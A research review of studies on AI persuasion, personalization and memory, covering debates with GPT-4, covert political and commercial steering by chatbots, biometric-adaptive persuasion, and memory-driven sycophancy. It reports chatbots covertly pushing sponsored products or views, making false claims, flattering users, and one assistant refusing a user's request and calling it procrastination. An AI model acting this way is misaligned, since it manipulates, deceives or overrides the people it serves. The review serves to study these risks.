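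Better evidence comes from Wayfair, an American online furniture retailer. Korganbekova and Zuber (a Wayfair employee) report an experiment with 9 million shoppers that ran from January 2020 to December 2021. Some shoppers saw products ranked by their browsing history, and the rest saw a list of bestsellers. Among people shopping for dining chairs, those with personalized rankings took about 4% fewer days to find a product. Buyers in that group were also slightly more likely to buy again in the same category over the following year.

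The paper's best-known result is that personalization reduced product returns by 10%, but this applies only to shoppers in the personalized group who bought an item the algorithm picked for them. Their return rate was about 5.6%, compared with 6.1% in the bestseller group. Shoppers in the personalized group who bought other items returned them about as often as the bestseller group did. This part of the comparison is not random because shoppers chose which item to buy, and those who buy from the top of a personalized list may have clearer tastes to begin with.

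The Wayfair study also gives some evidence against one kind of exploitation that has worried regulators, in which platforms use personal data to push products with higher profit margins. Buyers in the personalized group paid 0.5% more per item, but Wayfair's profit from them did not rise significantly. Dining chairs are a favorable case, though, because half of returning shoppers wait more than a week between visits, which gives a passing mood time to fade, and buyers can return a chair they don't want. A borrower who regrets a loan after spending the money doesn't have that option. Neither this study nor the three above included a question about whether people regretted their purchases.

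Korganbekova and Zuber also estimated the value of a longer browsing history. Apple's Safari browser can delete a site's record of a visitor after seven days of inactivity, so they retrained Wayfair's algorithm on only the last seven days of browsing. Its accuracy fell by nearly half, and in their simulation the benefit to consumers fell from $25 to $20. In the ad network, by contrast, a click history began to replace location data within minutes. Added data therefore reaches diminishing returns at very different speeds, depending on how often people buy the product. Wayfair's algorithm used only browsing within one product category, so even here the extra data was more of the same kind.

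The $25 and $20 figures are less informative about manipulation than they look. The simulation infers how much people value a chair from what they click and buy, and it assumes they know their own preferences, so it would count a purchase someone made in a weak moment as a benefit.

In *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2024) compared the products in targeted ads with the alternatives. They argue that these ads' value to consumers is "more often posited than empirically demonstrated". Jiang, in *Discussion: "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"*, summarizes their second study of 493 participants and 2,370 products. Targeted products gave consumers a larger surplus (the value of a product minus its price) than randomly picked products, but a smaller one than products from an online search. Prices in the ads were on average 25% higher than in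 search results, and the ads more often came from vendors with an F rating. An earlier version, *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (2022), found higher prices even for identical products.

The targeted products were more relevant mainly because participants had already searched for them, which suggests that the ads did less to help people discover products than to bring them back to ones they already knew about, often at a worse price. The study compares offers and does not measure how many people accept the worse one, but it does show that the benefit of targeting depends on what the ad is compared with. A targeted ad can be better than a random one and still leave someone worse off if it stops them from searching.

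*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of the Chinese shopping sites Jingdong and Taobao. The study found that personalized recommendations narrowed the choice of products and lowered the quality of shoppers' decisions. It compared people with and without personal accounts, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In economic theory, a better match can also leave the buyer worse off. In *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms*, Bergemann and Bonatti model a monopoly platform that uses its data to match shoppers with the right products, and they find that privacy rules can still make consumers better off. In an example with invented numbers, a woman finds boots that are worth $80 to her and cost $60, so she gains $20. With more data, a platform finds her a pair worth $100 to her, but the seller can tell how much she wants them and charges $90,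 so she gains only $10.

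## Chatbots that argue with personal details in hand

The advertising studies measured the added effect of using personal data to choose which product or ad to show. A chatbot also writes the message, and it can change its argument after every reply. If it has details about the person, it could pick the argument most likely to persuade them.

An early paper, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), reports that messages ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles had more influence than non-personalized ones, across four studies with 1,788 people. Researchers have since tested personalization in live conversations, mostly about politics. The two best-known results seem to disagree, since one suggests that a few personal facts make a chatbot far more persuasive and the other suggests that they add almost nothing.

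### Debating GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute written debates. Participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then drew one of 30 topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and randomly assigned each participant to argue for or against it. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates of each kind, the opponent could see the participant's six answers, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to use them to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

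When GPT-4 had personal details about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward were 81.2% higher than those of people who debated a human without such details (confidence interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 lacked the details, the odds were 21.9% higher than with a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Humans who could see their opponent's details were no more persuasive than humans who couldn't.

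The paper also says that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. This figure is the 81.2% increase in odds converted to a probability, not a count of debates won. Odds that are 1.812 times as high correspond to a probability of 1.812 / (1 + 1.812), or 0.644.

The main comparison both replaces a human with GPT-4 and adds personal details, so measuring the effect of the details requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error, which *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed in September 2026. In the corrected figures, the details raised the odds by 48.7%, with a margin of error from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase (p = 0.07). The researchers now urge caution in crediting the result to personalization, since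 GPT-4 may be persuasive without it. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 with personal details can beat ordinary people in a short debate, but weak evidence that the details are the reason.

### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the larger set of experiments, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants did not have to defend an assigned side. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

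The researchers tried three ways to personalize the conversations. The simplest added the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it to the model's instructions. Another trained the model on earlier conversations, each paired with that participant's rating, explanation, and nine demographic and political facts. The third used all of this data to train a second model, which scored the chatbot's possible replies and picked the one most likely to persuade the participant.

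Averaged over all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes did more:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
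| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The gap is smaller for leading commercial models, where using a persuasion-trained model to pick replies added only 0.63 points, not much more than personal information did.

### Why odds and percentage points give different impressions

An 81% increase sounds enormous and 0.43 points sounds trivial, but the two numbers use different units. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The same increase in odds can therefore mean very different changes in the number of people persuaded. In this table the starting shares are invented, and the odds rise by 81.2% in every row:

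| Agree after debating a human | Agree after debating personalized GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 3.7 points |
| 20% | 31.2% | 11.2 points |
| 50% | 64.4% | 14.4 points |

In none of these cases does the share of people who agree rise by 81%.

The British experiments measured persuasion in points, as average movement along a scale. An effect of 8.5 points could mean that everyone moved by 8.5, or that one person in five moved by 42.5 and nobody else moved. A small gain can also look larger in relative terms, since adding 0.43 points to 8.5 makes a chatbot 5% more persuasive.

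Salvi and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis, in which people who debated personalized GPT-4 ended up 0.36 points closer to their opponent's side, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who debated a human. The scale spans four points, so this equals 9 points out of 100, close to the 8.5 points that the British researchers measured for chatbots without personal data.

But the two studies measure from different baselines. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the debate study, reports the average movement in each group for the first 820 participants. After debating a human, people moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side. After debating personalized GPT-4, they moved 0.14 points toward it, or 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. So more than half of GPT-4's advantage came from the backward movement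 of people who debated a human. The researchers suspect that people partly persuaded themselves by writing arguments for their assigned side.

### How far the two results conflict

| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 Americans | 76,977 Britons |
| Participant's task | Argue an assigned side | Discuss a political position freely |
| Personal data | Six demographic facts | Initial view and the reasons for it, with nine more facts in two methods |
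| Baseline for the main result | A human debater | No persuasive conversation |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
| What personal data added to AI | 48.7% higher odds (−2.9% to +127.6%) | 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |

Only the last row bears on whether personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive, and its results are compatible. If an 81.2% increase in odds corresponds to 9 points out of 100, then a 48.7% increase corresponds to about 6 points on the logarithmic scale that such models use. The margin of error would run from just below zero to about 12 points, which includes 0.43. This conversion is rough, but it shows that the debate study, with 150 debates in each condition, was too small to distinguish a large benefit from a tiny one.

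The British experiments were large enough to tell the difference, so they are the better guide to what a few personal facts add in an ordinary political conversation. Those facts could still have helped more in the debates, for two reasons that neither team tested. People who argue an assigned side don't reveal what they really think, so the demographic facts were GPT-4's main clue to their views. GPT-4 was also told to write only one or two sentences in each stage of the debate, so its choice of argument mattered more.

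*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies and found that AI and human persuaders did equally well on average. Only one of the 12 comparisons involved personalization, and it came from the GPT-4 debates, so pooling studies doesn't yet help show whether personal details make chatbots more persuasive.

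### How AI beat expert persuaders

The average showing that chatbots and humans are equally persuasive is already out of date. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (June 2026) tested newer models against much stronger human opponents. They added a follow-up survey in November. They didn't test personalization, but their results help explain what makes a chatbot persuasive without it.

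The opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed people's views by 4.6 points more than they did on a 100-point scale. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2. Later, 43 of the debaters were able to practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

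The AI normally answered within a second, in 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it then tied with the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the reason is the quantity of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they changed people's views. In the 2025 experiments, too, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

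This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because slowing the AI also changed the length of its messages and the number of claims it made, and the 13 groups differed in other ways. But people's ratings of the slowed AI fit the explanation. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how well it understood them fell by only 7.

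The chatbots' claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Instructing another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making more claims. In the 2026 experiments, a persuader's share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied.

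Under Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, offering someone reasons is rational persuasion as long as the person can weigh them. Few people can check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and participants were poor at noticing the false ones. A chatbot may therefore bypass a person's judgment without knowing anything about them.

AI also had the advantage in an experiment with real money. People talked with AI or with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

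The effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision. These were also brief conversations with an unfamiliar AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that such trials could understate or overstate the influence of an assistant that someone uses regularly.

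### Donation appeals for the right and the wrong reader

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) also uses money as its outcome, and it does test personalization, though with short posts instead of conversations. In two experiments, Americans read six posts that asked for donations to six cancer charities, and divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited the opposite kind of reader. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might get a post aimed at a young, secular, left-wing woman.

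In the first experiment, with 658 people, correct personalization did not significantly increase donations, and false personalization reduced them. In the second, with 642 people, correctly personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. Still, readers in both experiments rated GPT-4.5's falsely personalized posts as less persuasive than its generic ones.

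The gain in the second experiment is worth about a quarter of a cent per post, and it is unclear why it appeared only there. Caffier and colleagues used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments, so the difference must come from the new readers, the new human writers or chance. The human writers in the second experiment wrote their personalized posts for people like themselves, which may have helped. Readers in that experiment rated GPT-4.5's generic and correctly personalized posts almost identically, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7.

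Because the six charities competed for the same ten cents, the experiments mostly show how an appeal redirects giving and provide less evidence about whether it increases the total. They also suggest that a wrong profile can be worse than no profile. Joined records carry this risk because an assistant can easily misread them.

### A chatbot that reads heart rate

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot data that, unlike demographic facts, changes from minute to minute. In their experiment, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had stated. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements after each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the data. Participants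 learned about this only halfway through the experiment.

Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, their opinions also shifted 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements (margin of error 0.06 to 1.07). People moved toward its position in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those without. That is about twice as often, which the paper also reports as 3.2 times the odds.

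These are large effects from a very small study, and the comparison is flawed because when the researchers withheld the measurements, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt. The instruction may therefore explain part of the difference. In a preliminary test, reviewers saw the chatbot adapt to emotion in 99.6% of cases when it had both the data and the instruction, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone. The measurements clearly changed what the chatbot wrote, but Wei and colleagues didn't show that the measurements had to be correct to produce the effects. With them, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, a style that might persuade people regardless of their heart activity. Giving the chatbot another person's readings would have tested this.

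Once participants knew about the measurements, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. But they always learned this halfway through, so they may also have been tired or used to the chatbot by then. The shift in opinions did not clearly change.

This trial comes closer than the others to manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, because the chatbot adapted to signals that people did not know they were giving. But the trial did not show that the chatbot exploited a weakness. A faster heartbeat might mean that someone is anxious or enjoying the argument.

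### Predicting persuasion from a posting history

In all of these trials, the chatbot had very little information about the person: four to six demographic facts, a short statement of the person's views with a few more facts, or some readings from a headset. None of the trials gave it months of records of payments, trips and orders. They therefore test whether a system can steer people and whether a little personal data helps, but not the effect of a cross-domain profile.

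*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer record, but to predict persuasion rather than attempt it. The data comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to comments that change it. For each opinion, the researchers collected its author's earlier Reddit posts and comments, 784 on average. Their system searches this history for relevant items, summarizes them in a short profile and passes the profile to a language model, which predicts whether a given comment will change the author's mind.

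With Meta's Llama 3.3, the profile raised the AUC from 0.654 to 0.683 and the F1 score from 33% to 47%. The F1 score combines the share of real changes of mind that the model detects with the share of its positive predictions that are right. With GPT-4o mini, however, the AUC fell slightly, from 0.642 to 0.630.

Older methods, which summarize a person's history without regard to the topic, often made predictions worse. With GPT-4o mini, they cut the F1 score from 25% to between 8% and 11%. Park and colleagues conclude that which facts about a person are useful depends on the topic of the argument. So a long history helps only if the system can find the relevant parts, and even then the improvement in AUC was modest.

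Better predictions of this kind may not make a chatbot more persuasive. The model may learn that some people change their minds easily, which raises the AUC but doesn't show which argument to use on whom. The history also comes from a single website, although people's posts about their opinions are probably more useful in an argument than their food orders.

### Whether a fuller profile would matter

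Personalization can help only if different arguments work on different people and the system can tell which arguments will work on whom. A trial that finds a small benefit doesn't show which of these conditions limited it.

Suppose a chatbot can choose between two arguments. The first is right for 60% of people and the second for the other 40%, and the right argument always moves a person by 10 points. In one invented world, the wrong argument works nearly as well and moves people by 8 points. In the other, it doesn't move them at all. The table shows the average effect:

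| What the chatbot knows | Wrong argument moves people 8 points | Wrong argument moves people 0 points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it always uses the first argument | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Partial data | 9.6 (right for 80% of people) | 6.4 (right for 64% of people) |
| Everything | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Partial data adds 0.4 points in both worlds, about what the British experiments measured. Complete data would add another 0.4 points in the first world but another 3.6 in the second.

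The best argument that richer data would add little is that people respond to political messages in much the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their 2025 results this way because earlier research also suggests it. Their chatbots already had each participant's own explanation of their view, which is probably more useful in an argument about immigration than a year of taxi receipts. Conversation also provides such information. In the same experiments, chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, perhaps because it could answer each person's objections. If people reveal the relevant details while chatting, the conversation can substitute for a stored profile.

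The best counterargument is that changing political opinions is a poor test of how useful payment and travel records are for manipulation. Whether someone takes out a loan or books a trip depends on their balance, when their rent is due and what they bought last week, and an app with their records has this information before they say anything. In the Alipay trial, changing only the timing of loan calls changed people's borrowing, though the trial did not show which records mattered. People are also less likely to explain themselves to a system that sends them an offer than to one that argues with them.

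The findings about information are also consistent with this argument. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why making more claims is more persuasive, but they mention the possibility that it makes a person more likely to encounter the one they find convincing. If so, a system with a good profile of that person could start with that claim. This would hardly matter in a 14-minute chat, where the AI has room for 37 claims, but it could matter a great deal in a phone notification, which has room for one.

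The evidence suggests that more personal data would add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in long political conversations. None of these trials directly tests whether it would help in short commercial messages. A company could test this by limiting its assistant to a single sentence and giving it the customer's own records, a stranger's records or no records. Including the stranger's records would separate the value of knowing the customer from the effect of telling the assistant to sound personal.

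## Assistants that remember a user over days and weeks

In most of those trials, people talked with an unfamiliar chatbot only once. People return to assistants such as Qwen and Gemini for months, and these assistants can draw on information stored from earlier conversations. This memory could harm a user in three ways. The assistant could push the user toward the operator's aim, such as a sale or a vote. It could flatter the user by agreeing with opinions it has stored. Or it could keep treating the user according to a past they want to leave behind.

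The evidence is strongest for flattery. Several studies have found that stored memories make models agree with people more, but they measured the models' answers, not the effect on users. One large trial of covert persuasion over weeks found a very small political effect, and nobody has run a similar trial with purchases. The evidence that assistants hold people to their past comes from long single conversations and a scripted scenario, not from memories kept for weeks.

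### How an assistant remembers

A language model does not retain a conversation after it ends, so an assistant that remembers a user has to save text elsewhere and give it back to the model later. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how software extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a new request, and inserts them into the prompt, the text that the model works from. If a user mentions in March that they are vegetarian, the saved note can change which recipe the assistant suggests in June.

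*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large chat assistants usually skip retrieval and put a fixed set of notes about the user into every new conversation. A note about the user's divorce is therefore in the prompt even when they ask for help with a spreadsheet. An assistant can also keep a running summary of past chats, search the old chats, or look things up in connected accounts, as Gemini does with email and photos.

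Connected accounts are the most direct way to turn an assistant's memory into a cross-domain profile. But chats alone can produce one, because people ask the same assistant about their health, job and money. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. Of all the memories, 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Most (84%) came directly from what the user had said.

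### Five days of relationship advice

Memory might help an assistant steer people if it made them trust the assistant or confide in it more. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this in a randomized trial at Google DeepMind and registered their main hypotheses in advance. The 992 participants each had one conversation of 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days, about topics such as setting boundaries or preparing for a difficult talk with someone.

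The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot started each day with no record of previous days. The memory chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier sessions. The survey chatbot received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the person's answers to a long questionnaire about their work, income, health, life events, hobbies, politics and personality. That profile covers as many areas of life as a super app does, but it is based on what people chose to say about themselves rather than on records of what they did.

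The personalization was noticeable. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the memory and survey chatbots 0.8 and 0.9 points higher than the control for how personal they seemed. Most other outcomes hardly differed:

| Outcome | Trend over five days | Effect of personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Rose | None detected |
| Perceived competence and usefulness | Rose | None detected |
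| How intimate people said the chats were | Rose | None detected |
| Personal details in people's messages | Rose | Rose faster with memory |
| Willingness to act on the advice | Rose | Lower on day one with both kinds |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Measured once | None detected |
| Regret about sharing information | Measured once | None detected |

People therefore warmed to the chatbot because they kept using it, whether or not it remembered them. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues summarize, also found that access to past chats had no effect on people's social and emotional health, but made them more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

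The result on personal details matters most for profiling. People in all three groups disclosed more as the days passed, but disclosures rose faster with the memory chatbot, even though its users did not rate their conversations as more intimate than the control group did. If this holds up, memory helps an operator collect more data, which people may not realize they are giving. The finding is tentative because the researchers had not preregistered this measure, and the average difference from the control group (3.34 disclosures against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance.

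On the first day, people in both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to act on the advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon puts people off. But the memory chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day and differed from the control only in its instructions to personalize, so the wording of those instructions probably explains at least part of the gap. By the fifth day, the gap for the survey group had shrunk by about half.

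To measure reliance, the researchers asked participants to list uses for a paper clip and offered them AI suggestions, some of them physically impossible. Neither personalized group accepted significantly more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more of the plausible ones on average, but this comparison was also not preregistered.

After the five days, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the survey group did not. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that the conversations caused the decline.

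These null results have limits. The researchers planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), so it could easily have missed smaller ones. They all work for a company whose parent sells an assistant with memory, though registering their hypotheses left them less room to choose convenient results. More importantly, none of the chatbots was given an operator's goal to pursue, so the trial tested whether memory makes people more open to influence, but not whether an operator could use memory to influence them.

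### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did give their chatbot an aim. They built a platform with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used another assistant could bring a document describing their preferences. Everyone used the platform for four weeks before the experiment so that they would be familiar with it.

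The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was to do this only when a conversation touched on a related topic, such as jobs or taxes, and in no more than a sentence or two. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

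| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the full scale, and on the monthly payment alone it was not distinguishable at all.

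One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it connects to many everyday topics, yet after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the argument.

The rarity of the covert mentions explains only part of the gap. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 for those it reached, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The roughly tenfold gap therefore combines a factor of two from people the message never reached and a factor of five from its weaker effect on those it did reach. The covert mentions were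 short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier chats had suggested many openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their views shifted no more.

The comparison probably exaggerates the long-run difference. People answered the questions right after the open conversation, while most covert mentions were days or weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, nearly three times the average, though these people may differ from the rest. The researchers canceled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so the trial didn't measure how much of the 21-point shift lasted. Effects of this kind faded substantially in Hackenburg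 and colleagues' experiments.

Some users noticed the bias. Compared with the control group, users of the biased chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher, out of five, for trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They did not send significantly fewer messages. A chatbot that argued harder would presumably persuade more users, but more of them would also notice the bias.

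A determined company could do more than this trial did by training a model to persuade instead of only adding an instruction. It also would not warn users beforehand, as the researchers had to, that they might see persuasive content. The trial provides little evidence about the value of a profile, because the chatbot used what it knew about a person's politics only to decide which side to argue, and no group used a version without the accumulated history.

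### Why purchases might be different

Two of the obstacles in that trial hardly exist in shopping. The chatbot had to wait for a suitable opening to bring up basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, whereas people who want to buy something raise the subject themselves. The effect of a political argument also has to last until election day, while a shopper can buy within a minute of reading a recommendation.

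Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested covert selling in a single session. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to pick an e-book from a real catalog and secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. These are the shares of people who chose a sponsored book, and the scores for how well they could identify the promoted titles:

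| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the persuasion weakened it, as in the political trial, but it still nearly doubled the share of sponsored choices compared with search, and most people didn't notice it. This is much stronger evidence of covert steering than anything in the eight-week trial.

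Switching someone from one book to another is also easier than getting them to buy a book they didn't want. When offered a dollar in place of their chosen book, people in the persuasion groups kept the book about as often as people in the search group. After learning which titles the shop had promoted, about 5 percentage points fewer kept it, but most were still content with the book the chatbot had steered them to. The books were free, and people may choose more carefully when they spend their own money.

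A shopping assistant's influence could grow or shrink over several weeks. A customer whose assistant recommends bad coffee three times will probably stop trusting it, while a voter gets no such feedback about an argument. But an assistant with months of orders could learn which products a person never compares with alternatives. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could repeat the eight-week design with a shopping assistant that secretly favors some sellers, and give it access to past orders for only half of the users.

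### How memory increases flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them rather than answer accurately. Training that rewards answers people like can produce it, even without a hidden instruction from the operator. The question here is whether remembering a user makes a model more sycophantic.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students took their everyday questions to a study chatbot, an average of 90 per person. The researchers then gave several models either a student's full chats or a short memory profile based on them, and asked the models for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the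 person was in the wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

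For three of the five models, a short profile increased flattery far more than the conversations it came from did. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because only the profile came with an instruction to personalize. GPT 5.1, the newest model they tested, shows that the effect isn't inevitable. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic when given long conversations unrelated to the student, so the length of the text can matter as well as its content.

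In a separate test, students rated how closely a model's explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the model a student's chats improved the match only when it could correctly infer the student's politics. This kind of mirroring depends on how much the model can infer from the record, which is a reason to expect more of it with richer profiles.

To look for the mechanism, Bensal and colleagues generated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals, and later asked a model a related question. They measured the share of questions that the model answered correctly without the history but answered with the user's mistake when it had the history. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation and 41.2% when it had notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science questions, the rate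 rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

The main reason seems to be what the notes leave out. If a user says it is fine to read a partner's messages and the assistant objects, a note may record the user's opinion but not the objection. With Mem0, sycophancy across such moral questions was about as high when the assistant had pushed back (42.1%) as when it had supported the user (43.7%). With Zep, another system, pushing back lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. Replacing the conversation with extracted notes increased sycophancy even when the researchers kept the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the instructions alone don't explain the increase.

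Because memory makes a model defer to the user, it can improve the model's answers as well as worsen them. When the user's stored belief was correct, it turned 72% to 87% of a model's wrong answers on moral questions into right ones.

Other tests report higher rates, but they deliberately sought out failures. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that make models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. They found a median failure rate of about 97% for memory-related sycophancy across 18 models. These figures show that the weakness is widespread, but they don't measure how often users run into it.

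Their benchmark also measures how often a memory from one area of a user's life distorts an answer about another. The median failure rate was 53%, and the worst combination was memories about education affecting answers about health. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that memories also skew the settings an assistant chooses when it uses other software. A memory can therefore distort an order or booking as well as an answer.

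None of these studies measured what the flattery did to people. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. If flattery from an assistant with memory has the same effect, an assistant that knows someone well could make them less considerate of others while they rate its advice highly.

### When the past overrides the present request

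An assistant can also do the opposite of flattering a user, by failing to adjust when they change their mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, October 2026), which reports three studies, calls this relational schema lock-in. A relational schema is the assistant's picture of a particular user and of how it should help them. In lock-in, this picture overrides the user's current request without their permission.

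The first study collected 118 public reports of assistants using people's history or resisting their wishes. In one, a user asked for a final image prompt. The assistant declined, listing the day's earlier "final" attempts and calling the requests procrastination. Such reports show that the behavior occurs, but not how often.

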